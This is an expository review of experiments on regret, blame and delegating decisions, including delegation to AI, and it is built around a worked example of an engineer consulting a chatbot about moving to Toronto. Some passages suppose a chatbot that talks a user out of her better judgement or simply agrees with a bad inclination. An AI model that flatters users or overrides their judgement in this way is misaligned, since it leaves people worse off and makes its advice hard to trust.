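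*Regret, blame, and division of responsibility in games* (Vravosinos, 2023) gives experimental evidence that players regret their own mistake less when they can blame the other player for a mistake too. In these games, both players' moves together determined what each received. The other player's mistake was to pass up a move that would have been better for that player and no worse for the first. Someone who ignored obvious warning signs about a job might feel less regret if they could blame a chatbot for not pointing them out. They would be shifting responsibility without having delegated the decision. The games had no adviser, though, only another player with their own interests.

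### Pooled results on delegation

In *Decision avoidance and post-decision regret*, Han, Quadflieg and Ludwig (2023) set out to test the common claim that handing over a decision protects people from regret, along with several related claims. They looked for studies of five ways to avoid a decision: keeping things as they are, doing nothing, postponing, delegating, and passing up an offer after missing a better one. They screened 864 articles and took 59 comparisons from the 13 with usable data, but no study of postponement qualified.

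They expressed each comparison as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average regret divided by the typical spread of individual answers. A negative *g* means people who avoided the decision felt less regret.

| What people did | Comparisons | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any form of avoidance | 59 | −0.23 | −0.48 to 0.01 |
| Kept the status quo | 33 | −0.45 | −0.74 to −0.17 |
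| Any form except keeping the status quo | 26 | about 0 | −0.33 to 0.29 |
| Delegated | 2, both from one paper | no pooled estimate | – |

The overall effect is small and not statistically significant (*g* = −0.23, *p* = 0.063). If regret follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen person who avoided the decision has about a 56% chance of feeling less regret than a randomly chosen person who made it, compared with 50% if avoiding the decision made no difference. For keeping the status quo, the chance is about 62%, and that effect is significant (*p* = 0.006).

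The small overall effect may be an overestimate. If journals published studies regardless of size or result, small studies should scatter evenly around the true effect. Here they leaned towards lower regret (*p* = 0.038 in a test for this pattern), which suggests that some small studies with less favourable results were never published. The studies also disagree by much more than chance would explain, since about 30% of the comparisons fell outside the range that should contain 99% of them.

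Han and colleagues found only two comparisons on delegation, too few to pool. Both pointed towards lower regret, as did another delegation study that didn't meet their criteria. These three results are some evidence, but two came from the same paper, so any quirk in how its researchers set up the choice would affect both. The review may also have missed relevant work, because it searched for delegation studies using words that begin with "delegat". Li and colleagues' abstract, for example, contains no such word.

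Han and colleagues conclude from other forms of avoidance that being able to blame something else doesn't seem to be enough to reduce regret, which counts against the usual explanation. Doing nothing gives people something else to blame, such as an earlier decision, yet it had no clear effect on regret. People who turned down an offer after missing a better one tended to feel more regret. This is an argument by analogy, and delegation could still be different, because a person or machine that made the choice is a much more natural thing to blame than one's own inaction.

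These effects are much smaller than the 1.5 standard deviations in Zeelenberg and colleagues' experiment. Some of the difference probably comes from asking about an imaginary student in a story with a very clear contrast. But the student also had no say in the computer's choice. People who delegate can regret the decision to delegate, as the football captain can regret not taking the penalty himself. Findings about people who had no choice therefore probably exaggerate how much relief people get from giving a choice away.

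Past experience can reverse the effect. In four comparisons where an earlier decision to keep the status quo had turned out badly, people who kept it again felt much more regret than people who changed course (*g* = 1.40). Han and colleagues suggest that people who repeat the choice feel they should have known better. None of these studies tested whether the same happens with delegation. If it does, users who rely again on a chatbot that has already misled them would feel little less regret by blaming it.

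The well-supported result for the status quo also complicates research on AI advice. If one chatbot tends to tell people to stay in their jobs and another tends to tell them to leave, users of the first should report less regret, even if both give equally good advice and neither changes how responsible users feel. A researcher comparing the two would have to account for what each one recommended.

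### Following bad advice against one's own judgement

Behavioral Scientist's *"Just Following Orders" Doesn't Let You Off the Hook Psychologically* describes a series of studies by Maayan Malter, Sonia Kim and Janet Metcalfe in which people in the role of following orders felt more culpable than people in the role of making the decision. The studies used moral dilemmas in which a decision leads to someone's death, including whom a self-driving car kills in a crash and how to reopen the economy during the Covid-19 pandemic. Malter and her colleagues combined responsibility, regret and guilt into one measure of culpability, so the result doesn't isolate regret. It does suggest that people can feel culpable for carrying out a choice somebody else made, and users who follow a chatbot's advice usually carry it out themselves.

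Kaitlin Woolley and Sunita Sah of Cornell University studied advice in *Kicking Yourself*, which Neuroscience News summarised in *Ignoring Your Better Judgment Increases Regret and Self-Blame*. They ran five studies with 3,200 participants in total. Participants chose between two lotteries, one with clearly better prizes. An adviser who knew no more than the participants did recommended the worse lottery to some of them. In four of the five studies, participants then won the lowest possible prize, 10 cents.

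People who had followed the bad suggestion felt more to blame than those who had decided alone, and felt they had had more control. Woolley and Sah's explanation is that someone who knew which lottery was better but gave in can later easily imagine having refused, which makes the outcome seem more avoidable. Participants didn't compensate by blaming the adviser more. Whether they had asked for the suggestion made no difference.

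When participants compared the options side by side, they wrongly expected to feel less culpable after following someone else's suggestion. People may keep believing the popular claim on so little evidence partly because it matches what they predict, and few of them get to compare the two experiences. This mistaken prediction is also a reason to be careful with vignette experiments about advice.

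The result doesn't establish that advice increases self-blame in general, for two reasons. First, the effect appeared only when people followed a suggestion against their own judgement, not when they rejected the bad suggestion or followed one they already agreed with. Second, people who decided alone presumably tended to pick the better lottery, in which case they were merely unlucky, while those who followed the adviser had passed up better prizes. Some of the followers' extra self-blame may come from having chosen worse. Measuring how much would require a comparison group that picked the worse lottery without advice.

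The finding still changes one prediction about the engineer. In the worked example, the harmful adviser that sent her to Houston cut her responsibility share to 0.3, which kept her regret down to 1.8. But if she clearly preferred Toronto and the chatbot talked her out of it, Woolley and Sah's results suggest that her share would not fall at all. With a share of 0.9 and a gap of 6, her regret would be 5.4, compared with 3.6 if she had decided alone, so the harm would show up in her answers.

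This check would miss a chatbot that merely agreed with her. If she already leaned towards a bad option and the chatbot told her it was a fine idea, she wouldn't have gone against her own judgement, so she would have no particular reason to regret listening. Low regret may therefore help to rule out advice that overrides people's good judgement, but not advice that encourages their bad judgement. Even this limited use depends on people having a clear view beforehand. In Woolley and Sah's studies one lottery was plainly better, whereas someone who asks a chatbot whether to move to Toronto often asks because she can't tell which choice is better.

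## Experiments on why people hand over a choice

Woolley and Sah's participants wrongly expected to feel less to blame after following someone's suggestion. That expectation could still lead people to hand over choices, in which case the number who use an adviser would be a poor measure of how good its advice is. Several experiments have therefore studied how people decide, before the outcome is known, whether to choose for themselves.

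### Hard choices

Steffel and Williams, in *Delegating Decisions* (2018), began with a pilot study of whether people expect delegation to reduce their responsibility. They asked 196 people to imagine an ice cream counter with only two flavours left, which they had ranked fourth and fifth out of 14. Participants imagined disliking a flavour they had picked themselves, and also disliking one they had let the server, Jenny, pick. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their own responsibility at 5.91 when they had chosen and 4.52 when Jenny had. Their rating of Jenny's responsibility rose from 1.69 when they had chosen to 3.27 when she had.

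The two ratings added up to about the same total in both cases, so participants seem to have thought of responsibility as passing from one person to the other. Counting the bottom of the scale as zero, they expected to keep 72% of their responsibility after delegating. That is far more than the student kept when a computer moved him in Zeelenberg and colleagues' experiments. Part of the difference is probably that someone who delegates has at least made the decision to delegate.

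A drop of this size would not hide much harm. In the worked example, the engineer's responsibility share would fall from 0.9 to about 0.65, and her regret in Houston would be 3.9, slightly more than the 3.6 she would have reported after choosing Toronto alone. The drop should be even smaller because she only took advice.

Steffel and Williams then tested whether people delegate more when a choice is hard, because a hard choice is easier to get wrong and so to regret. In one experiment, 366 students in San Diego were given earphones to listen to an advertisement and then keep. They could pick a pair themselves or have the experimenter pick the pair he or she thought best. The table shows how many people delegated in this experiment and four others. The earphones were real, as were the jelly beans that other volunteers ate, but the remaining choices were imaginary.

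| Choice | What made it hard | Delegated the easy version | Delegated the hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earphones | The two pairs were similar | 11% | 28% |
| Jelly bean to taste | 25 flavours instead of 5 | 17% | 28% |
| Surgery after a car crash | Medical jargon instead of plain language | 20% | 38% |
| New doctor | Each doctor was better in one important way | 29% | 44% |
| Film, chosen by a friend who had seen both | The two films were similarly appealing | 57% | 79% |
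| Film, chosen by a friend who had seen neither | The two films were similarly appealing | 30% | 54% |

People delegated the hard version more often every time, although the jelly bean result missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). The earphone result is the weakest evidence about regret, because many of those who delegated may not have cared which colour they got. The hard choice was between silver earbuds and grey ones, and students in a pretest rated its difficulty at only 2.61 out of 7.

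Steffel and Williams tested this explanation in the experiment about doctors. They told some of the 815 participants that they would have to keep the new doctor for a year or pay a fee, and others that they could switch at any time. The higher stakes did not reliably change how many delegated. However, participants rated the binding choice as only slightly more important (4.93 against 4.56 out of 7), so this was a weak test. The surgery experiment is better evidence against indifference, since the imaginary patients risked paralysis.

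The two versions of the surgery experiment offered the same options in different wording. Even among participants who later answered every question about the scenario correctly, those who read jargon delegated more often (38% against 14%), so a failure to understand the scenario probably doesn't fully explain the difference. A chatbot could accidentally have a similar effect. If it gives the engineer fifteen dense paragraphs about pensions, visas and elder care, the choice may feel harder, and she may be more inclined to ask it to tell her what to do.

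People also delegated more often to a friend with more expertise. Overall, 68% of participants let the friend choose the film if the friend had seen both, compared with 42% if the friend had seen neither. That gap is slightly larger than the one between hard and easy choices (66% against 44%). Steffel and Williams emphasise that difficulty increased delegation even to the friend who had seen neither film, which suggests that people weren't delegating only to get a better choice. But in a pretest, people rated that friend's relevant expertise at 3.75 out of 7, perhaps because they thought a friend would know their taste.

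The film experiment is closer to AI advice than most studies of delegation are, because participants who delegated would still have carried out the choice themselves. They agreed to ask the friend which film to rent and then rent that one, like a user who tells a chatbot "just pick one for me" and does what it says.

### Regret or disappointment

Hard choices may make people expect regret, but they also take more thought and leave people less sure what they want. Steffel and Williams tried to isolate regret in their fourth experiment, in which 823 people imagined another visit to Jenny's ice cream counter. The two available flavours were either close together or far apart in the participant's own ranking, and either fairly attractive or unattractive. Participants rated how much they would like Jenny to choose, from 1 (choose without her help) to 7 (let her choose).

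If people delegate to avoid disappointment, they should do it most when both flavours are bad. Those who want to avoid regret should instead delegate most when the flavours are close, because they could then easily wish they had picked the other one. The results fitted the regret explanation better. Preference for delegating averaged 3.76 for close flavours and 3.37 for distant ones, but hardly differed between unattractive and attractive flavours (3.64 and 3.50).

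The flavours offered make this result less convincing. In the attractive pairs, the easy choice was between a participant's first and seventh favourites, and the hard one was between the fourth and fifth. Only the easy choice included the participant's favourite flavour, which few people would need help choosing. In the unattractive pairs, the best flavour available was always the eighth favourite. Participants still found the close pair harder, but they were about equally willing to delegate both choices (3.69 for close flavours and 3.58 for distant ones). The film experiment doesn't have this problem, because the best film available was always the participant's fourth favourite.

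Steffel and Williams also asked participants to imagine choosing alone and being unhappy with the flavour, and to rate how they would feel. They then fitted a mediation model, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each of several possible intermediate steps. They concluded that only anticipated regret directly leads people to delegate, while anticipated disappointment contributes at most by way of regret. These are the three routes that were statistically significant:

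| Route from close flavours to delegation | 95% confidence interval, in points on the 7-point scale |
|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.18 to 0.41 |
| Difficulty, then regret | 0.003 to 0.04 |
| Difficulty, then disappointment, then regret | 0.001 to 0.03 |

Close flavours raised the preference for delegating by 0.39 points in total, and the two routes through regret accounted for little of that. Even the upper ends of their intervals add up to only 0.07 points. Most of the effect went through difficulty but not through regret as the researchers measured it. People may have wanted to delegate a hard choice because it was tiring, or because they had no clear preference.

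The measure of regret is also questionable. Participants rated four statements: that they should have known better, that they had made a mistake, that they would kick themselves, and that they would feel responsible. The last statement measures felt responsibility. If it predicts delegation, that shows that people delegate to avoid responsibility, but not that they delegate to avoid regret. It also fitted worst with the other three, so the analysis would be more convincing without it.

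A bigger problem is that none of the disappointment items measures how disappointed the person would be. Three are about having no control over the result, such as feeling powerless to get a good flavour, and the fourth is about not wanting either flavour. Someone who thinks nothing can be done to get a good flavour has little reason to expect Jenny to find one. The model therefore mostly compares self-blame with helplessness, so it isn't surprising that self-blame did better.

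The order of the questions also matters. Participants said whether they wanted Jenny to choose before they rated their regret, so someone who had just asked for her help might have rated regret highly to justify asking. To test whether anticipated regret causes delegation, researchers could have a random half of participants think about regret before choosing, as Simonson did with his shoppers. If that half delegated more often, regret would be the likely cause. The fourth experiment shows that people who expect more regret are slightly keener to delegate, but it doesn't show that regret is the main reason people hand over hard choices.

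People can also delegate a choice instead of avoiding it. In the last experiment, students imagined visiting a tea shop. When the shop sold 30 teas, 37% bought one if nobody offered to help, and 86% bought one if an employee offered to recommend a tea. When it sold only six, the offer made almost no difference (64% bought tea without it and 61% with it).

If larger decisions work the same way, chatbots will lead some people to act on offers they would otherwise have let lapse. People tend to feel less regret after keeping the status quo than after changing it, so this help could increase their regret even when it makes them better off.

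### Choosing for other people

Steffel and Williams had earlier worked with Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham on choices that affect someone other than the chooser, and the three summarised their results in a management article in The Irish Times, *Research gives insight into why delegation occurs*. In seven experiments, participants chose meals, hotels, investments or tasks. They were two to three times as likely to delegate if the choice affected others and the options were unappealing. They also expected to feel worse about a bad outcome for someone else than about the same outcome for themselves. That feeling could equally be regret or guilt.

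One experiment separated felt responsibility from blame. Participants imagined choosing a hotel from an unappealing list for themselves, for a boss who would know who had chosen, or for a boss who would not know, according to Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’*. They delegated more when the boss would know than when the boss would not, so blame mattered. But they also delegated more for a boss who would not know than for themselves. Steffel (2016), in *With great power, comes great responsibility*, infers that the prospect of feeling responsible for someone else's bad outcome is enough to make many people delegate.

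Steffel, Williams and Perrmann-Graham also found that having to choose for others did not make people similarly keen to postpone the decision or flip a coin. This is hard to explain if people only wanted to avoid comparing the outcome with what another option would have brought. In regret theory, a coin should work as well as a colleague who is no better at choosing, because either way the person doesn't make the selection. The researchers' explanation is that a coin can't take responsibility, so whoever flips it remains fully responsible.

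The same explanation fits their findings on human delegates. When both options were unappealing, participants were willing to delegate to a co-worker with no relevant expertise. They were less willing if they would remain officially responsible for the result. They also avoided delegating to people of lower status, whoever was officially responsible, because they expected to be blamed anyway.

By these standards, an AI is a poor delegate. It has no official position, an employer can't discipline it, and a manager who lets it choose the hotel will usually still be held responsible for the choice. In these respects it resembles a coin or a very junior assistant. Unlike a coin, though, an AI can give reasons, and many people regard it as an expert. If people delegate mainly to pass on responsibility, we would expect them to use AI only to the extent that they think it can take some of that responsibility.

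These findings fit the engineer's situation better than the ice cream example does. If she and her partner move to Toronto, her partner will have to change jobs and her father will see less of her. She might be willing to risk her own career but still want someone else to decide what happens to her partner and father.

### Effort, expertise and confidence

People may also delegate because choosing is tiring, because they think the delegate will do better, or because they doubt themselves. Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2026), in *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions*, tried to separate several motives by offering delegation where it could not help. In their first experiment, 589 British participants chose between lotteries for real money. For the last choice in each of three blocks, they could pay to copy one of five earlier participants, whom the researchers had rated on decision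 quality and willingness to take risks.

In one trivial block, participants chose between two lotteries with the same prizes, one paying more on heads and the other on tails. No skill could help, so anyone who delegated could expect to lose the fee, which they paid if the computer picked that block for payment. When participants saw the ratings but not the earlier participants' earnings, 54% still delegated for a fee of 10 pence and 44% for a fee of £1, although participants earned only about £4.40 on average from their choices.

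This is the clearest evidence so far that people's willingness to use a delegate doesn't prove they benefit from it. Leaving aside any relief participants felt, the £1 fee was almost always more than they could have gained from better decisions, even in the harder blocks.

The motive is harder to establish. Regret theory predicts delegation here, as it does for the captain's penalty. Freer and colleagues attribute the result to "blame shifting", but they use the term for every kind of decision avoidance that doesn't help the person decide better, including avoidance of regret. They did not measure regret separately and suggest that future work should. Participants who described themselves as inclined to shift blame delegated somewhat more often, as did those who described themselves as nervous or trusting.

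Some participants may also have paid to delegate because they thought the delegate would do better, even at guessing heads or tails. When they could see quality ratings but not earnings, more than 90% of those who delegated chose someone with a high rating, and the difficulty of the task made no difference to whom they chose. If they had only wanted someone to blame, any of the five would have done. But this evidence isn't conclusive, because choosing a higher-rated person cost nothing extra.

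Freer and colleagues' second experiment tested whether people delegated to save effort. Its 200 participants had to complete the last task themselves before they could delegate it, so delegating only added work. The delegation rate was about 7 percentage points lower than in the first experiment, a difference of borderline significance. Among participants who answered every comprehension question correctly on the first attempt, the rate was about the same in both experiments. Effort therefore seems to explain only a small part of the delegation, although the two experiments used different people and were more than two years apart.

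Participants did delegate more often when the choice was complex. The rate was about 11 percentage points higher when they had to divide money among six lotteries than when they faced the trivial choice. Some of them probably wanted help with a difficult task, which is a sensible reason to delegate if the help is good and cheap enough.

Self-doubt may explain why people delegate more when others depend on them. In *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* (Bao, Edelson and Hare, 2026), participants saw two circles of dots and chose which contained more. They then rated their confidence, under a payment rule that rewarded honest ratings. The answer affected only their own pay in some rounds and the pay of everyone in their group of four in others.

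Participants were equally accurate in both kinds of round but less confident when the group's money was at stake. In another version, Bao and colleagues told 108 new participants after each round whether they had been right, and regularly summarized their performance in each kind of round. These participants were still less confident when deciding for the group. In a version with no group, raising a participant's own stake from 15 to 60 points did not lower confidence, so the larger sum of money doesn't explain the result.

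Some participants also did a version in which they could pass the decision to a panel of experts who were right either 90% or 70% of the time. They delegated more for the group than for themselves, but only to the 90% panel. Bao and colleagues built a model in which people compare their confidence in themselves with their confidence in the experts, and may also like or dislike delegating in itself. In the model, the fall in confidence was enough to reproduce the extra delegation, without assuming that people dislike responsibility more when others are involved.

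This seems to conflict with Steffel's finding that people delegate to co-workers who know nothing about the decision, but the tasks were very different. One circle had more dots than the other, and a participant who was fairly sure which one would lose money by passing the choice to a panel that was wrong 30% of the time. With two bad hotels, there may be no right answer for an expert to know, so people lose little by choosing a delegate for some other reason.

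Self-doubt and fear of responsibility may also be parts of the same process. Bao and colleagues suggest that people might lose confidence because they expect others to blame them, or because they would feel guilty about losing others' money. The experimenters told each group how much a member had earned for it, so members could have expected blame. If fear of blame lowers confidence and low confidence leads people to delegate, then fear is still a cause of delegation and acts through confidence.

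The distinction still matters for judging whether delegating helps. Someone who delegates because they doubt themselves is trying to get a better result and should care how good the delegate is. On average, Bao and colleagues' participants preferred to keep control and earned less as a result. Losing confidence probably helped some of them, because it led them to hand hard rounds to experts who were better than they were. Similarly, an engineer who underrates her judgement could still gain by asking a chatbot that compares pension schemes better than she does.

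### Handing choices to AI

Some recent experiments test whether people will use AI to get rid of responsibility. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) offered participants an AI or another person to make a moral choice for them. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025), people divided money with a stranger and could involve ChatGPT. *Passing the Buck to AI* (Mei, Pang and colleagues, 2025) studied how people who habitually leave decisions to others use AI suggestions. None of the three studies measured regret.

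| Study | What the AI did | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Hüholt and Szech | Chose between two donations | Delegation, responsibility and beliefs about AI |
| Tontrup and Sprigman | Carried out a payment | Money given and responsibility attributed to the AI |
| Mei and colleagues | Suggested answers | Reliance and time spent reading explanations |

Hüholt and Szech ran two experiments with 5,639 participants. By default, $5 went to a charity that would give one child a mosquito net, but participants could switch to a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers paid the donation for one participant in ten. Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision, some to an AI and others to another participant. In the first experiment, with 800 people, mostly students, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to a person. In the second, with much broader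 samples of Germans and Americans, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to a person.

Earlier research found that people dislike machines making moral decisions, at least when they judge those decisions from outside. Hüholt and Szech argue that people feel differently when they have to make the decision themselves, because delegating to an AI lets them avoid responsibility. Participants who delegated rated their own responsibility 0.76 points lower on a 5-point scale, and a further 0.24 points lower if they delegated to an AI.

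These ratings can't show that delegating made people feel less responsible. Participants decided for themselves whether to delegate, and those who felt little responsibility from the start may have been more willing to do so. The rating also combines how responsible people felt with how responsible they wanted to be and how strong a moral duty they felt to decide. People who don't want responsibility will both score low on it and delegate more.

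The reasons participants gave in the first experiment suggest another explanation. Of those who delegated to the AI, 44% said it would make a better decision and 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of those who delegated to a person, 4% gave the first reason and 44% the second. These percentages make the AI look less useful for shifting responsibility, but far more people delegated to it. With about 400 people in each group, they correspond to the following numbers:

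| Reason given | Delegated to the AI | Delegated to a person |
|---|---|---|
| It would make a better decision | 30 | 1 |
| To hand over responsibility | 13 | 12 |

Almost the same number of people chose the AI as chose the human in order to hand over responsibility. Most of the AI's extra popularity came from people who said it would decide better, though they had no information to support this. The AI was a neural network that the researchers had trained on the choices of participants who did not delegate, so it imitated people who were much like the human delegate.

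Hüholt and Szech suspect that participants talked themselves into trusting the AI so that they could delegate with a clear conscience. In the second experiment, the donation was real for some participants and imaginary for others. Those who could delegate to an AI rated its abilities slightly higher when the donation was real (2.81 out of 5, against 2.63). Those who could delegate only to a person gave AI the same rating in both cases. This fits their explanation, but participants may also have reasoned that researchers wouldn't let an AI direct real donations unless it was good at it.

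Making the donation real also increased delegation to the AI, from 26% to 30%, but reduced delegation to a person, from 21% to 16%. If people delegate to escape responsibility, real consequences should have increased both. Hüholt and Szech had not predicted the drop in delegation to a person. They suggest that people feel a duty to decide for themselves when the alternative is another person, while an AI seems like a different kind of procedure.

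People may also prefer to delegate to an AI because it won't resent being asked. In research on delegation at work, described in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*, people thought it less fair to be asked to make a decision than to give advice, and they thought worse of whoever asked them to decide. Avoiding resentment can't explain much of Hüholt and Szech's result, because their human delegate had nothing extra to do, but it could make AI considerably more attractive in an office or a family.

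Hüholt and Szech deliberately kept regret after the outcome out of the experiment. Participants knew that if they delegated, they would never learn which charity got the money. This makes the choice of delegate easier to interpret, since both delegates offered the same protection from bad news. But chatbot advice usually can't protect people from regret in this way, because they see what happens afterward, as the engineer will when she decides whether to move to Toronto.

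Tontrup and Sprigman gave each participant $10 to divide with a stranger. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35% did so even though it made the experiment much longer, and they gave significantly less money. For comparison, other participants could use an ordinary computer program that followed the same steps. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that people felt less bad about being selfish when an AI with apparent agency did the transfer.

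Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, and those with a generous disposition were more likely to do so. This makes it less plausible that those who involved it were simply more selfish. Participants who thought the AI bore more responsibility for the transfer were also more likely to use it. This is some evidence that users think an AI, unlike a coin, can bear responsibility for a decision.

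The study is more informative about guilt than regret. Participants knew exactly what they would get and had no better option to discover later. They might have felt bad about how they treated the recipient, but not about missing out on more money. Tontrup and Sprigman call this guilt a moral cost and infer it from how much people gave.

Experiments on cheating suggest that vague instructions make it even easier for people to avoid feeling responsible. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, 95% of participants reported truthfully when they did a task themselves. About 75% stayed honest when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow, but over 84% were dishonest when they only gave it a goal. Someone who gives an AI agent a broad goal, like "get me the best job", may also find it easy not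 to feel responsible for the agent's methods.

Mei and colleagues' experiment is the closest to ordinary advice, because participants made the final decisions themselves. The researchers asked 810 people to distinguish facts about food from myths and let them ask an AI for suggestions. People with a stronger tendency to pass decisions on to others were more likely to ask for suggestions and to rely on them. They also spent less time reading the AI's explanations, while people who usually gather information carefully before deciding spent more.

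These are correlations, and Mei and colleagues measured reliance, so the experiment can't show whether anyone relied on the AI to feel less responsible or to avoid regret. It does suggest that the people most drawn to AI advice are the least likely to notice when it is wrong. They may also differ from other people in how much they usually regret their decisions, whoever advises them. If so, a survey that found less regret among frequent chatbot users than among infrequent users could be measuring a difference that existed before either group used one.

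## Experiments on responsibility and regret after AI advice fails

Although an AI has no official position, people may still hold it responsible when its advice goes wrong, as they would a human adviser. To test this, researchers describe or produce a bad outcome and vary whether a machine or a person helped with the decision. Some measure the user's regret or felt responsibility, and others how harshly other people treat the user.

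### Early experiments with computers

Promberger and Baron (2006), in *Do patients trust computers?*, asked people to imagine deciding whether to have an operation after a physician or a computer program made a recommendation. Participants were more likely to follow the physician's recommendation. They also said they would feel less responsible if they followed a recommendation than if they decided against it.

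That doesn't establish that advice reduces responsibility, because both people in the comparison received a recommendation. Following advice could have no effect, while rejecting it could make people feel more responsible than if they had received none. The preference for physicians may also be out of date, because in 2006 few people had used a program that could discuss their worries and explain its reasons in plain language.

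Bogard and Shu (2022), in *Algorithm aversion and the aversion to counter-normative decision procedures*, studied whether people regret relying on an algorithm partly because doing so is unusual. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, summarise the results, which match what norm theory predicts: going against the norm increased regret more than using an algorithm did, and people's usual aversion to algorithms reversed where using one was the norm.

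In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) studied punishment with real money. At a German university, 149 people tried to solve ten logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count towards another participant's pay. That participant earned a bonus if one randomly selected answer was correct. About half of the 149 could delegate to another person in the study, and the rest to an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room.

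Participants could also raise or lower the pay of the person whose decision affected them, by up to 40 units (€4). They set an amount for each possible case without knowing which one had occurred.

| Whose answers counted | Average change in pay after a good outcome | After a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Own, when a person was available | +20.28 | +7.29 |
| Another person's | +20.94 | +8.26 |
| Own, when the algorithm was available | +23.78 | +8.53 |
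| The algorithm's | +27.00 | +12.96 |

Every average is positive, so "punishment" here mostly means a smaller reward. After a bad outcome, participants were more generous to someone who had delegated to the algorithm than to someone who had used their own answers (*p* = 0.041). Delegating to a person made no significant difference (*p* = 0.559).

Feier and colleagues conclude that people may escape punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people, but they don't report a direct test of that difference. Delegating to the algorithm left people 4.43 units better off after a bad outcome, and delegating to a person left them 0.97 units better off. A calculation from the *p*-values suggests that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five if the type of delegate didn't matter. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a machine can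 shield people from punishment than that it shields them more than a person does.

Participants didn't seem to exploit any such leniency. Of those who could delegate to the algorithm, 56% did, compared with 46% of those who could delegate to a person, but the difference wasn't significant. Participants who thought they had made more mistakes were more likely to delegate, whether to the algorithm or to a person.

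### Regret after asking an AI instead of a colleague

Kornowicz and colleagues measured regret itself. Their analysis covers 245 people in the UK who imagined that they had just joined a consulting firm and had to write a market analysis, but didn't know how to start. In the scenario, they see that others in the office usually ask either an AI tool, such as ChatGPT, or a senior analyst for help. The others are colleagues in some versions and a manager in the rest. They then ask the AI or the analyst themselves, and the client complains that the report lacks critical insights.

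Each participant read one of eight versions, all with this bad ending, and completed the Decision Regret Scale, scored here as an average from 1 to 5.

| Whom the employee asked | Whom others usually ask | Regret, norm set by colleagues | Regret, norm set by manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool | Senior analyst | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| AI tool | AI tool | 3.82 | 4.01 |
| Senior analyst | Senior analyst | 3.13 | 3.28 |
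| Senior analyst | AI tool | 3.10 | 3.42 |

Regret was 0.89 points higher when the employee had used AI, after adjusting for participants' sex, age and education. That is about 22 points on the scale's usual range of 0 to 100. Going against the norm added only 0.25 points on average. Whether colleagues or a manager had set the norm made no significant difference.

Using AI raised regret by 1.14 points when others asked the analyst, but by 0.62 points when others used AI. A norm of using AI therefore weakened the aversion to AI but did not reverse it, whereas such a norm reversed it in Bogard and Shu's experiments. Kornowicz and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because Bogard and Shu sometimes measured regret with a single question and studied medical and sports decisions, which involved more risk than a market analysis.

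These results partly support the prediction that regret will fall as AI advice becomes normal. After the same complaint from the client, participants reported about half a point less regret about using AI if others used it too. Regret about asking the analyst should have risen when AI was the norm, but it rose by only 0.06 points, which was not significant. Asking a senior analyst is still a respectable way to decide, so the result might differ for an employee who had asked nobody.

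It is less clear why AI use led to more regret. Kornowicz and colleagues argue that people blame technology less than they blame humans, so more of the blame stays with the user. They base this on participants' written answers, because they didn't ask for ratings of responsibility. Answers that blamed the expert stood out only when AI was the norm and the employee had asked the analyst anyway. When participants explained how they would justify the choice to their manager, many said they had overestimated the analyst or AI they had used.

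Another explanation is that the two employees had different forgone outcomes, since each could have chosen the other's source of help. If participants thought the analyst would usually give better help, they would think the AI user had missed out on more. One participant wrote that a senior analyst might have given better and more personal guidance. In the formula, the AI user's gap could then be larger even if the responsibility share was the same. The Decision Regret Scale can't distinguish these explanations because its score mostly reflects whether people think the choice was a good one.

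In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska had 212 participants read stories about buying airline tickets, buying a winter jacket and investing in shares. The outcome of the option not chosen was the same whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human expert. In one version of the ticket story, an adviser recommends waiting, the customer waits, and the price goes up. Buying earlier would have saved the customer the same amount with either adviser.

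Among participants who read about someone following bad advice, regret didn't differ significantly between the AI and the expert. This fits the idea that Kornowicz and colleagues' result came mainly from what people thought they had missed, but the evidence is weak because the measure was so noisy that the study could easily have missed a real difference. The study used Marcatto and Ferrante's scale, and answers to its two regret items were only loosely related. The reliability of the regret and disappointment scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, while researchers usually want at least 0.7.

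### How much responsibility an AI takes

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked about responsibility directly in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. Across four experiments, 1,801 participants read about a two-member team that processed loan applications at a bank. One member was human, and the other was either an AI system or another human. The bank found that the team had made a mistake, but participants didn't learn which member had caused it.

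In three of the experiments, some or all participants imagined being on the team. They used sliders to divide responsibility between themselves and the other member, where 100 meant that the participant was entirely responsible.

| Mistake | Own responsibility with a human colleague | Own responsibility with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (first experiment) | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| Loans that clients couldn't repay (third experiment) | 48.5 | 58.9 |
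| Discrimination (fourth experiment) | 45.3 | 55.6 |

People took 7 to 10 points more responsibility when their teammate was an AI. In the second experiment, which asked only about somebody else's team, participants assigned the human about 12 points more responsibility when the other member was an AI.

Nyilasy and colleagues' explanation is that people think an AI has less autonomy than a person. An AI works within limits set by others, so the human seems to be the one who could have questioned or overridden a decision. In the second experiment, differences in perceived autonomy accounted statistically for 5.3 of the 12 points. But participants rated autonomy right after responsibility, on similar sliders, so some may have wanted their answers to be consistent. The researchers also didn't measure perceived autonomy in the experiments where people judged themselves.

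The results also imply that participants held the AI largely responsible. They assigned it 41 to 52 points, compared with 52 to 59 for a human colleague. In the worked example, harmful advice lowers the engineer's regret whenever her share of responsibility is below 0.6. All three averages for people with an AI teammate are below that level, two of them only slightly.

These shares may be too low for someone like the engineer. The bank had blamed the whole team, so dividing the responsibility roughly in half was natural. A teammate also does part of the work, but the engineer's chatbot only recommended Toronto, and she made the final decision.

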